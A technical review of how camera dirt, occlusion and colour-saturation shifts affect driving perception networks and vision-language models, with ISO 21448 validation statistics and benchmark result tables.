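For small failure rates, the number of runs needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit is roughly 3 divided by that limit, provided no run fails. If the plan allows one failure, the number is about 4.7 divided by the limit. The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts, because adding runs after a failure until the result looks good makes the stated confidence false. If the simulator always produces the same outcome from the same inputs, repeats of an identical simulation count as one run.

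Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical amount of data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that showing statistically that perception is better than a human's would take about 5 billion frames, even in its most favourable case with redundant systems.

### Combining exposure with damage

A severe loss of performance may matter little if the condition is rare. In this invented example, dirt blocks a lens for 1% of driving time, and the share of pedestrians that the network misses rises from 2% with a clean lens to 20% with a blocked one. If pedestrians are equally common in both conditions, the overall miss rate is

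0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0198 + 0.0020 = 0.0218

About 9% of all misses (0.0020 / 0.0218) therefore happen while the view is blocked. The dirt causes slightly fewer, about 8%, because the network would have missed some of these pedestrians anyway.

The result depends heavily on how often the lens is blocked, and the available road records contain no reliable figure for this. If the lens is blocked 0.1% of the time, blocked time accounts for 1% of the misses, and at 5% it accounts for 34%. The calculation is still useful for comparing improvements. Halving the dirty-lens miss rate from 20% to 10% would prevent about as many misses as lowering the clean-lens miss rate from 2% to 1.9%.

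Misses caused by dirt may last longer than others, because a fixed splash can hide the same pedestrian in frame after frame. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception, therefore uses a separate rule for each condition to link errors in single frames to dangerous sequences. This link is essential because image scores alone are a poor predictor of driving performance.

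### How ISO 21448 turns the figures into an argument

ISO 21448 is the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It defines this safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits in performance (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). A network that can't see through mud falls under this standard, while a camera with a broken circuit falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 mentions a sensor blocked by ice as something that may require the driver to respond.

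In the standard's terms, the mud is a triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour. An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target is a test result that supports the claim of meeting it. Applied to a dirty lens, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer identifies a hazardous behaviour, such as braking too late for a pedestrian, and sets an acceptance criterion for the harm.
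2. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as mud or colours so pale that the network confuses signal lamps.
3. If the risk is too high, they change the system, for example by adding a lens washer or restricting when the function is available.
4. They set validation targets, test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones.
5. The manufacturer decides whether the evidence supports release and monitors the cars in service.

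*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation using the standard's emergency braking example, in which unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions by human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that the event rate is no higher than a tolerable rate A, the car must drive a distance of −ln(0.05) / A without an event. If the limit for late braking when dirt blocks part of the camera's view were one event per 10 million kilometres (another invented figure), the car would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without one.

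An annex to the standard allows a shortcut, which splits the rate in two:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering condition × chance of failure when it occurs

Suppose field data show, with 97.5% confidence, that a pedestrian crosses in front of a car with a blocked lens at most once per 10,000 kilometres. The acceptable failure rate is then at most one in 1,000 such encounters. To show with 97.5% confidence that the car meets this limit, engineers could stage or simulate 3,688 independent encounters, all without a failure. Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 95%. This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but it depends on the test encounters resembling those on the road.

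In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) object that the standard's related example for deriving a tolerable rate considers only one path to harm. Fog and low sun can also delay braking, so the manufacturer has to add up the risks from all known triggering conditions. If ten conditions share the limit equally, each gets a tenth of it, and the dirty-lens test needs about ten times as many encounters. They also point out that exposure can depend on the system. A car that will not start with a dirty lens will encounter fewer pedestrians in that state, so exposure figures from an older model may not apply.

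A good result with a clean lens also does not carry over to a dirty one. Patel and Jung chose a lidar setting that kept the average share of wrong detections at about 9% in clear weather, but the same setting gave 17% in rain. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause, but whether the setting met the 10% limit had to be tested again in those scenes.

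The standard sets no pass mark for a detector on muddy or faded images. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion and can justify it by showing, for instance, that the system is at least as safe as existing ones or that it prevents more harm than it causes. Putze and colleagues found that the clauses on risk evaluation, triggering conditions and test strategy don't require numbers, so a manufacturer may assess every risk qualitatively. ISO is preparing a second edition, which reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

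Putze and colleagues quote the standard as also requiring that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, even if the average risk is low. In the invented example, dirt accounts for only 9% of misses, but a pedestrian who meets a car with a blocked lens is ten times as likely to go undetected. The manufacturer has to justify that risk separately or prevent the car from driving with a blocked lens.

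## What recorded-image tests show about occlusion

A dirty lens can reduce a perception network's score by almost nothing or by more than half, depending on the kind of dirt, how testers produce it and whether the network also receives lidar data. Some of the best-known studies date from before 2025, and newer networks have outperformed the ones they tested, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing types of occlusion.

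### Mud and water on the lens

Park and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on real dirt. They tested eight pixel-labelling networks on the CLP images, which were taken through contaminated glass. The table covers five of the networks, with the glass 0 or 5 cm from the camera. Scores are intersection over union in percent, averaged over the classes.

| Network | Clean, 0 cm | Water, 0 cm | Condensation, 0 cm | Mud, 0 cm | Mud, 5 cm |
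|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 24.2 |
| SoMA | 57.4 | 55.2 | 32.7 | 36.1 | 22.5 |
| Mask2Former | 41.1 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 17.3 |
| SAM | 35.2 | 29.6 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 14.6 |
| VMamba | 30.9 | 24.1 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 6.7 |

At 5 cm, all eight networks scored less than half as much through mud as through clean glass at the same distance. Water never lowered any network's score by more than about 10 points. However, each scene received only one kind of contamination, so the mud and water scores come from different scenes, some of which may be harder. That could explain why DINOv2 did better through water than through clean glass. The comparison between mud at 0 cm and at 5 cm is more reliable, because the team moved the same dirty plate in front of the same scene. Some averages in the paper also don't match the individual scores they summarise. DINOv2's average,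 for example, is 47.4 in the text and 45.4 in the table, so the individual scores are safer to use.

Four of the networks in the table were trained on labelled images with all three kinds of contamination. The exception, SoMA, was trained only on clean images but still scored within two points of DINOv2 through mud at 5 cm. An ordinary network trained on clean images may do worse than SoMA or DINOv2.

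An older benchmark found the opposite order, with water far more harmful than mud. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, applied 19 corruptions to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, most of them at three severity levels. Panoptic segmentation labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, so two overlapping cars count as two. Its usual score is panoptic quality:

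PQ = (sum of the overlaps of all matched objects) / (matches + ½ · false alarms + ½ · misses)

Overlap is measured as intersection over union and must exceed 0.5 to count as a match. If a network matches eight of ten cars with an average overlap of 0.8 and reports one car that doesn't exist, PQ is 6.4 / 9.5, or about 0.67. The table gives PQ in percent for the OneFormer network with two image encoders, which turn pixels into features.

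| Corruption | Encoder | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droplets on the lens | Swin-L | 67.2 | 34.9 | 47.7 | 36.6 |
| Droplets on the lens | ConvNeXt-L | 68.5 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 31.6 |
| Mud on the lens | Swin-L | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Mud on the lens | ConvNeXt-L | 68.5 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.7 |

The abstract's claim that lens droplets and Gaussian noise are the most harmful corruptions holds for droplets only at level 1, where they lowered the score more than any other corruption. At level 3, snow, two kinds of noise and two kinds of blur were all worse. The droplet levels also aren't in order of difficulty, since both encoders did better at level 2 than at level 1.

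In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, first released in 2020, Ceccarelli and Secci found that raindrops impaired car detection more than dirt did. They overlaid 36 pictures of dirt and five of raindrops on KITTI images and ran six detectors on them. The four single-camera detectors had an average precision of 86% to 89% on clean images, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least 70%. Averaged over the dirt pictures, their precision was 84% to 88%, and with the worst dirt picture it was 74% to 78%. Averaged over the raindrop pictures, it was 67% to 74%, and with the worst raindrop picture it was 21% to 41%. The two stereo detectors lost less precision, but the test altered images from only one of their two cameras.

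The two older studies are not independent evidence about raindrops, because Wang and colleagues took their droplet masks from software that Ceccarelli and Secci had published. If those masks are unusually harsh, both studies overestimate how much raindrops impair the networks. Wang and colleagues suspect that distortion around the drops is what impairs them.

The mud results probably differ because the wet soil on the CLP glass was dense and hid large parts of the scene, while the older tests used separate spots that left most of the picture clear. The camera, scenes and tasks also differed, so neither ranking of mud and water should be treated as general.

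Real and synthetic tests give more consistent results for condensation, which blurs a large area. In CLP, condensation at 0 cm lowered the eight networks' scores by 11 to 25 points, and the worst of the three condensation pictures on KITTI severely affected all six detectors. In both kinds of test, networks tolerate light contamination well, whether real water on glass or a few synthetic specks. The amount of change in the picture is therefore a better guide to the loss of performance than the type of contaminant. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between OneFormer's PQ and structural similarity, the measure that Occluded nuScenes used to compare its dirt and water levels.

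### Whether lidar makes up for a dirty lens

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so mud on a camera doesn't affect it. In 2023, Yu and colleagues pasted photographed mud over camera images to test how much the lidar protects detectors that combine the two sensors. The newest comparable test is in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), where Kumar, Brophy and colleagues imitated soiling by blurring parts of the image, much like the haze in Occluded nuScenes. The scores are mean average precision on nuScenes, in percent.

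| Study | Detector | Sensors | Clean | Dirty lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | DETR3D | cameras | 34.9 | 14.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | PointAugmenting | cameras and lidar | 46.9 | 40.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | MVX-Net | cameras and lidar | 61.0 | 45.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | TransFusion | cameras and lidar | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | BEVFusion | cameras and lidar | 67.9 | 65.3 |
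| Kumar and colleagues | BEVFusion | cameras | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Kumar and colleagues | BEVFusion | cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 |

Two different networks share the name BEVFusion, and the two teams appear to have used one each. Even so, both versions lost about 4% of their score with lidar. Without lidar, the loss was 41% in the newer test and 59% for DETR3D in the older one. Part of that gap may be due to the type of dirt, because blurring removes less of the image than opaque mud does.

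With lidar, dirty cameras lower the detection score only slightly, mainly because the detectors that combine the two sensors relied little on the cameras. The newer BEVFusion scored 64.7 with lidar alone. Adding clean cameras raised the score by 3.8 points and adding dirty ones raised it by only 1.0, so the dirt removed about three-quarters of the cameras' contribution. Lidar can't help with a task that only a camera can do, such as telling a red signal lamp from a green one.

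The protection also depends on how the network combines the sensors. MVX-Net scores 45.5 with dirty lenses, well below the 56.8 of CenterPoint, which uses only lidar. Their designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network can do worse with a dirty camera than with no camera. Yu and colleagues argue that a combined detector that loses one sensor should never do worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor.

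None of the detectors that combine camera and lidar met that standard when the lidar failed. The three that Yu and colleagues tested detected nothing without lidar points, even though their cameras were clean. Kumar and colleagues simulated a degraded lidar by deleting points at random, and BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 50.1. Both teams degraded one sensor at a time. Road spray can dirty the camera and lidar together, so these results can't show how well a car would detect other road users after an hour behind a lorry on a wet motorway.

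### Pedestrians hidden by other objects

In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a large single-stage detector, on KITTI three times and tested it on 709 pedestrians from the same dataset. It missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely occluded ones.

The miss rate for partly occluded pedestrians was about 10%, estimated from the detection counts. On average, each training run found about 412 visible, 145 partly occluded and 90 heavily occluded pedestrians. At the stated miss rates, the test set must contain about 425 visible and 123 heavily occluded pedestrians. That leaves about 161 partly occluded ones, of which about 16 were missed. The figure is approximate because the heavily occluded group includes some pedestrians whose KITTI label is "unknown".

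| KITTI label | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| Fully visible | 3% |
| Partly occluded | about 10% (estimate) |
| Largely occluded | 27% |

The miss rate roughly triples from each occlusion label to the next. The labels are broad categories rather than measured percentages, so they can't show how many more pedestrians a detector misses for each extra 10% of the body that is hidden, but a simulator test could measure this.

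Occlusion explains only part of the increase. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2 for the visible ones, so they would look about a fifth smaller even if nothing covered them. The rates also depend on the detector's confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. A lower threshold would result in fewer misses but more false alarms.

Miss rates could be much higher in other places. When Onyenweaku and colleagues ran a KITTI-trained detector on 350 images from Lagos, Nigeria, that they had labelled, its average precision fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The camera, streets and labelling rules all differed from KITTI's. The Lagos labels also don't record occlusion, so the result can't be broken down by how much of each person was visible.

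Even when a detector finds an occluded pedestrian, its box may be inaccurate, and a miss rate doesn't measure that error. Among the largely occluded pedestrians that YOLOv8x detected, 15% had boxes more than 10% too short, compared with 1% of the visible ones. If software estimates distance from box height, a box that is 10% too short makes a person 17 metres away appear to be almost 19 metres away.

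What hides the pedestrian also matters. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates misses of pedestrians hidden by objects, by other pedestrians, or by both. A single miss rate counts these errors equally, but if a detector misses one person in the middle of a group and finds the others, the car still has a reason to brake. If it misses a child behind a parked van, there may be nothing else to brake for.

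### Patch size and patch position

Patches of the same size can affect detection very differently depending on which part of a pedestrian they cover. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared the miss rates of several pedestrian detectors according to which body joints were hidden. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate significantly, and lower-body joints raised it most. A typical case is a person behind a car with only the head and upper body showing. Because these were real scenes rather than controlled patches, people with hidden legs may also have had more of the body covered. Even so, a test that always covers the upper half of a pedestrian would probably underestimate the effect of parked cars.

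The position of an occluding patch in an image can matter far more than its size. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a pedestrian 1.83 metres tall and 40 metres away is about 33 pixels high and perhaps 12 wide, which is less than 0.1% of the image. A patch only slightly larger than that can hide the pedestrian completely, but a patch a hundred times as large hides no one if it covers only sky.

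The size of a patch matters more when a tester averages over many random positions. A patch that covers 5% of the image will hide a given small object about 5% of the time, and one that covers 10% will hide it about 10% of the time. The average loss over a fleet therefore depends largely on how much dirt there is, even though the loss on any one car depends on where the dirt is.

The dirt pictures on KITTI varied in both the size and the position of the dirt. One detector, FastBox, scored between 78% and 87% on them, but the effects of size and position can't be separated. Yu and colleagues come closer to isolating position, because they removed one whole camera at a time. DETR3D lost 11.0 points without the rear camera, 9.1 without the front one and 4.9 without the rear-left one. The rear camera in nuScenes has a wider view than the others, which probably explains part of the difference.

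### Convolutional and transformer networks

A transformer can relate distant regions of an image directly, unlike a convolutional network with its small filters. It might therefore cope better when part of the image is hidden, because it can use the surroundings. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that transformer encoders are more robust, but their detailed results are less clear.

Of the two encoders in the OneFormer table, Swin-L is a transformer and ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. ConvNeXt-L kept more of its clean score under the heaviest mud (94%, against 89% for Swin-L), but Swin-L kept more under the heaviest droplets (54%, against 46% for ConvNeXt-L). Wang and colleagues put ConvNeXt slightly ahead over all the corruptions.

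Older convolutional designs did much worse. Panoptic-DeepLab with a ResNet encoder averaged 33.0, compared with 55.9 for OneFormer with ConvNeXt. But OneFormer is also much larger, with at least 220 million parameters compared with about 47 million for Panoptic-DeepLab. OneFormer's encoder is convolutional too, so convolution alone can't explain the gap.

The newer CLP results suggest that differences in score come from training rather than architecture. DINOv2 and SAM are both transformers, and Park and colleagues gave them the same decoder, the part that turns features into pixel labels. Through mud at 0 cm, DINOv2 scored 40.2 and SAM 26.0. Each network's score was about three-quarters of what it had been through clean glass, so DINOv2's lead in mud comes mostly from its higher score through clean glass. An engineer choosing a network for a dirty lens should compare scores on dirty images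 rather than rely on architecture.

### Vision-language models

Mammen and colleagues published the newest test of vision-language models under lens occlusion in October 2026. They asked five models, each with roughly 10 billion weights or fewer, questions about driving scenes. Two, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 and DriveFusionQA, were built for driving. The occlusion consisted of blurred ellipses. The table gives accuracy in percent on the two larger question sets with the clearest results. NuScenes-QA-mini asks about the presence, number and state of objects, and DrivingVQA uses multiple-choice questions from French driving-theory tests.

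| Model | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | NuScenes-QA-mini, occluded | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 | 44.7 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0 | 36.3 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3 | 37.2 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

The only large change is Alpamayo-1.5's drop of 6.4 points on NuScenes-QA-mini, which is about 71 of the 1,117 questions and unlikely to be chance. The other differences are 2 points or less and could be chance, even if every question is treated as independent. On STRIDE-QA, a third question set that covers distances and directions, all five models were right less than 20% of the time with clean images, so occlusion could not lower their accuracy much. The fourth set has only 50 questions, too few to measure a small change.

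Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that concentrates a model's attention on the parts of the image it already attends to. It raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on the occluded NuScenes-QA-mini images by 8.5 points, more than occlusion had lowered it. The gain on clean images was almost as large, at 8.0 points, so the method did not specifically counter occlusion. It lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 3.8 points. The method usually added less than a second per question, which is still a long time for a moving car.

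LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy could have stayed steady for reasons other than robustness. The ellipses may have missed the object the question was about. The model may also have answered from the wording alone, since the answer to "Are there any cars?" is usually yes on a city street. DriveBench had already found that such models rely on this kind of guess when the image is poor. In DrivingVQA, which has two to four options per question, guessing would get 25% to 50% right if each question has one correct answer, so scores of 44% to 56% can't fall far.

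Gains and losses can also cancel out. LLaVA-OneVision got about 497 answers right with clean images and 499 with occluded ones, but that could mean that only two answers changed, or that 100 became wrong and 102 became right. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did not test occlusion, but they found something similar when they darkened the images for Alpamayo R1, a related model that plans a path and explains it. The average path error rose by only 0.05 metres, from 2.00 to 2.05, but the explanation changed by at least one word in 39% of 1,996 clips. In 52% of the clips, the path moved by more than 5 metres in total over its 64 points, or roughly 0.6 metres per point.

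Occlusion can change how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones without a matching change in accuracy, so neither measure can replace the other. Mammen and colleagues calculated an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the important parts of the image contributed to each answer. They then measured how often a correct answer had lower uncertainty than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For LLaVA-OneVision on NuScenes-QA-mini, this fell from 64.7% to 60.2% under lens occlusion, although accuracy hardly changed. For Alpamayo-1.5, it rose from 51.7% to 60.5% while accuracy fell.

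A tester can check more directly whether a model uses the image by repeating the questions with a blank picture and with a picture of a different street. If accuracy stays the same, the questions don't test vision. If it falls, the tester can place the patch over the object each question is about, then place a patch of the same size over an irrelevant part of the image. A model that uses the object should lose accuracy when the object is covered, and little or none when the patch is elsewhere.

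## What recorded-image tests show about saturation

Tests on stored images cover colour saturation far less well than occlusion. The main one for driving is DriveBench, a benchmark for vision-language models that *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* introduced in 2025. It tested 12 models on 1,261 questions about 200 annotated moments from nuScenes recordings. Each model answered with clean images, with images corrupted in 15 ways, and with no images.

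### The "Saturate" and "Lens Obstacle" corruptions

"Saturate" changes the saturation channel of the whole image in HSV, so it can alter brightness as well as colour. It may strengthen or weaken the colours, and the appendix doesn't give the factors or direction used for the test images, so a lower score can't be attributed specifically to fading or to boosting. "Lens Obstacle" adds a blurred ellipse that looks more like a water drop than mud and affects only part of the image.

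The table gives averages over the 12 models, calculated from their individual scores. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the percentage of right answers. For the open questions, another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded each answer from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Number | Clean | Saturate | Lens Obstacle | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, multiple choice | 200 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 35.4 |
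| Perception, open | 200 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| Prediction, open | 61 | 40.7 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 24.4 |
| Planning, open | 600 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 52.3 | 47.4 |

The table omits 200 multiple-choice questions about the car's own future steering and speed, because most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Except on the prediction questions, neither corruption lowered the average by a full point. But the last column shows that the models scored slightly higher on the open perception questions with no image than with a clean one, so the stable averages are weak evidence of robustness.

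### Answers without an image

The multiple-choice perception questions ask whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right. "Going ahead" is correct about half the time, so a model can score about 50% by always choosing it.

| Model | Clean | Saturate | Lens Obstacle | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 56.5 |
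| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 50.5 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| DriveLM | 40.0 | 34.0 | 40.5 | 23.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 did almost exactly that, and no corruption could lower its score. GPT-4o scored as well with a black image as with a clean one. GPT-4o could beat 50% without a usable image because each question gives the camera's name and the object's position in the image, which are clues to where the object is heading.

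*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* checked this by marking the object with a red box in the image instead of giving its coordinates. In the paper's supplement, the smaller Qwen2-VL scored 56.0% with clean images, 55.5% under Saturate, 54.5% under Lens Obstacle and 50.0% with no image. Seeing the clean image therefore raised accuracy by only 6 points, or 12 of the 200 questions. Compared with clean images, the model got one fewer question right under Saturate and three fewer under Lens Obstacle.

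The larger Qwen2-VL seems better suited to this test, since its accuracy fell to 23.5% without an image. But that is below the 33% expected from random choices, so it may often have declined to answer, which would count as wrong. On clean images it scored 60%, only 20 more correct answers than always answering "going ahead" would give. Its unchanged score under Saturate is therefore weak evidence that it could still extract the visual information it needed.

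Automatic grading of open answers hides the problem further. In one published example, the grader gave the larger Qwen2-VL 75 points for an answer based on a clean image and 75 for one the model had made up without an image. A benchmark that gives both answers the same score can't measure the harm from a moderate colour change.

The 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Tests of newer models still need the no-image control. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* also describes a second useful check, which is to name the corruption in the question. When this was done, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.5 points for Saturate and 3.8 for Lens Obstacle, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 17.7 and 31.4. Some models began to reply that they could not determine the object's movement. In a car, such a reply could be safer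 than a lucky guess, but the models seldom gave it unprompted.

### Where Saturate did lower scores

The prediction questions are the exception. Saturate lowered the average by 5.3 points, against 1.5 for Lens Obstacle. Eight of the 12 models did worse under Saturate and four did better. The largest losses were:

| Model | Clean | Saturate | Lens Obstacle | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 45.1 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 4.9 |
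| InternVL2 | 45.5 | 30.0 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DriveLM | 44.3 | 29.7 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 49.4 | 39.4 | 41.6 | 5.6 |

InternVL2 performed better with no image than with any of the three kinds of image, so giving a model an altered image can apparently produce worse results than giving it no image.

These losses may overstate the danger on the road. A typical question is which objects the car should notice first, second and third, what they are doing, and how the car should respond. Up to 20 of the 100 points are for an object's category and visual description, which in this dataset often includes colour, as in "black SUV". A model that calls a brown car red could lose points even if it judges that car's movement correctly. With only 61 questions, a few badly graded answers could also shift a model's score noticeably.

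The team repeated the test with four models on a second dataset, BDD-OIA, in which models must choose the right driving action. Scores are F1, a combination of precision and recall, in percent. Three models stayed within 1.3 points of their clean scores under both Saturate and Lens Obstacle. Phi-3.5 fell from 29.1 to 20.7 under Saturate and to 25.3 under Lens Obstacle. It scored 15.4 without an image, so Saturate removed about 60% of what the image had contributed. Phi-3.5 also fell to 17.4 when the images had fewer colour levels, but only to 27.7 under motion blur. This suggests that it depends on colour more than the other models do, although simulated snow lowered its score the most.

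The models' scores stayed steady, but people did much worse on the corrupted images. They answered 14 of 15 multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clean images, 10 with Lens Obstacle and 7 with Saturate. The team tried not to reuse the same moments for different corruptions, so the Saturate scenes may have been harder. Loss of colour alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because people can usually tell whether a car is turning in a black-and-white film. If the scenes were equally hard, Saturate must have been strong enough to destroy detail through clipping, so it did not test ordinary fading.

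The choice of questions also makes DriveBench a poor test of colour. It excludes cases that were confusing even for people, including some where only a turn signal showed that a car was about to turn. This was reasonable for a study of typical scenes, but it removed some of the questions for which lamp colour matters most.

Stable answers in words also don't guarantee a stable planned path. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that output driving plans, follows one scene as blur increases. A comparison model's planning score fell from 94.4 on the clean image to 86.4 at a blur radius of 5 pixels, and at 6 and 8 pixels its planned path left the drivable area. This example shows that a plan can degrade slowly and then fail abruptly, which a test at a single severity level would miss. It can't show how often such failures happen, because the team picked the scene for the comparison model's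 failure.

### Why a tint can do more harm than fading

Research on general image recognition better explains how colour affects a network, though most of the images are unrelated to driving. Le and Kayal start with the first layer of a convolutional network, where each unit multiplies the red, green and blue values in a small patch by learned weights and adds the results. A unit can respond to a red area beside a green one, but it can't represent an edge regardless of colour, because swapping the colours reverses its response.

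A single standard unit, trained to tell diagonal edges in random colours from noise in patches of 5 by 5 pixels, was right 50% of the time after 1,000 training steps, no better than guessing. A small network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9%. A deeper network can therefore learn to detect edges regardless of colour, but ordinary training doesn't force it to. In a trained VGG-16 network, the best unit in the second layer identified edges at most 63% of the time, while the best units in the third layer did so 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the angle.

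Le and Kayal then tested whole networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that include cars and trucks. They compared a standard network with one whose first layer responds to edges of any colour:

| Test images | Standard network | Network with edge units |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.8% | 77.5% |
| Shifted colours | 61.4% | 73.2% |
| Colour negatives | 32.7% | 76.3% |

The edge units lowered the score on normal images by about 5 points but prevented most of the drop on altered ones. So most of these objects can be recognised without absolute colour, though a standard network still relies on it. The result doesn't measure a saturation shift, because the shifted images changed in hue but only slightly in saturation, and a negative also reverses light and dark.

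Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to separating fading from a change of hue. They laid 27 plain colours over 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, with a transparency of 0.4. If this means that the overlay supplies 40% of each pixel, a mid-grey overlay fades a red jacket from RGB (200, 60, 40) to (171, 87, 75), reducing the difference between red and green from 140 to 84. A pure green overlay changes a grey road from (120, 120, 120) to (72, 174, 72), which makes a colourless surface strongly green.

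| Overlay | DenseNet | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 85.8% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Mid-grey | 80.8% | 81.9% | 74.9% | 60.6% |
| Green | 62.7% | 51.7% | 66.4% | 11.6% |
| Magenta | 62.9% | 49.3% | 67.3% | 12.1% |

Across all six networks in the study, the grey overlay lowered scores by an average of 4.6 points, while the green and magenta overlays each lowered them by about 32. The grey overlay reduces contrast as well as saturation, so the loss of saturation probably accounts for only part of the 4.6-point drop. The green and magenta overlays are more like a severe white-balance error than a saturation shift, because they tint grey objects too.

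Hu and Shi suspect that green did so much damage because the training set contained too many green pictures, but that can't be the whole explanation, since magenta, which contains no green, was just as harmful. Both are strong tints that move the whole picture away from normal photographs. Under the green overlay, GoogLeNet lost 9 points and AlexNet lost 60, so one network's result is a poor guide to another's.

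Neither study increases saturation while keeping hue and brightness fixed. Zhang and Zhu's "saturation" test increases contrast, which removes texture and sharpens outlines, so it doesn't test colour saturation either. Networks trained on deliberately misleading images did better on it than standard networks. This fits their greater reliance on shape but doesn't show how they would handle stronger colours.

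Testers have to measure how a colour change affects the driving task itself, because the size of the shift in a network's internal description of the image is an unreliable guide to the harm. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* found that for some kinds of corruption, a larger internal shift went with a larger change in the model's hazard score, but for others the link was much weaker.

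### Which driving tasks depend on colour

The clearest case is a distant traffic light at night, when the position of the lit lamp does not help identify the signal. A camera might record a red lamp as RGB (250, 60, 50) and an amber one as (250, 170, 50).

| Change | Red lamp | Amber lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | (250, 60, 50) | (250, 170, 50) |
| Halve S in HSV | (250, 155, 150) | (250, 210, 150) |
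| Remove all colour in HSV | (250, 250, 250) | (250, 250, 250) |
| Remove all colour with the luma blend | (116, 116, 116) | (180, 180, 180) |
| Double S in HSV, with the cap at 1 | (250, 13, 0) | (250, 150, 0) |

Fading makes the lamps' colours more alike, and in HSV they end up identical. The luma blend leaves the amber lamp brighter, but a network can't safely rely on that difference because distance and exposure also affect brightness. Boosting moves the two colours further apart, so fading is the more obvious danger for lamps, as long as boosting doesn't clip a channel and change the hue.

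Removing the colour in HSV also makes a white road marking at (220, 220, 220) and a yellow one at (220, 190, 60) identical. With the luma blend, the yellow line becomes a grey of 184, which could look like worn white paint. A lane-keeping network may still follow the line, but a network that has to tell temporary yellow markings from permanent white ones may choose the wrong lane.

Brake lights and ordinary rear lights are both red, so a network has to recognise braking mainly from the extra brightness and the additional lamp in the middle. Colour helps it distinguish a rear light from a headlight, and a brake light from an amber turn signal. Some American cars have red rear turn signals, which it has to distinguish from brake lights by their blinking.

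Traffic signs usually combine colour with a distinctive outline, symbol or text, so a stop sign in greyscale is still an octagon with a word on it. CURE-TSR, a traffic-sign benchmark from 2017, includes both colour removal and a dirty lens, so researchers can compare their effects on the same task. However, it uses images of individual signs, and a classifier may depend on a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene first. A red border can help the detector find the sign even if the symbol is enough to identify it.

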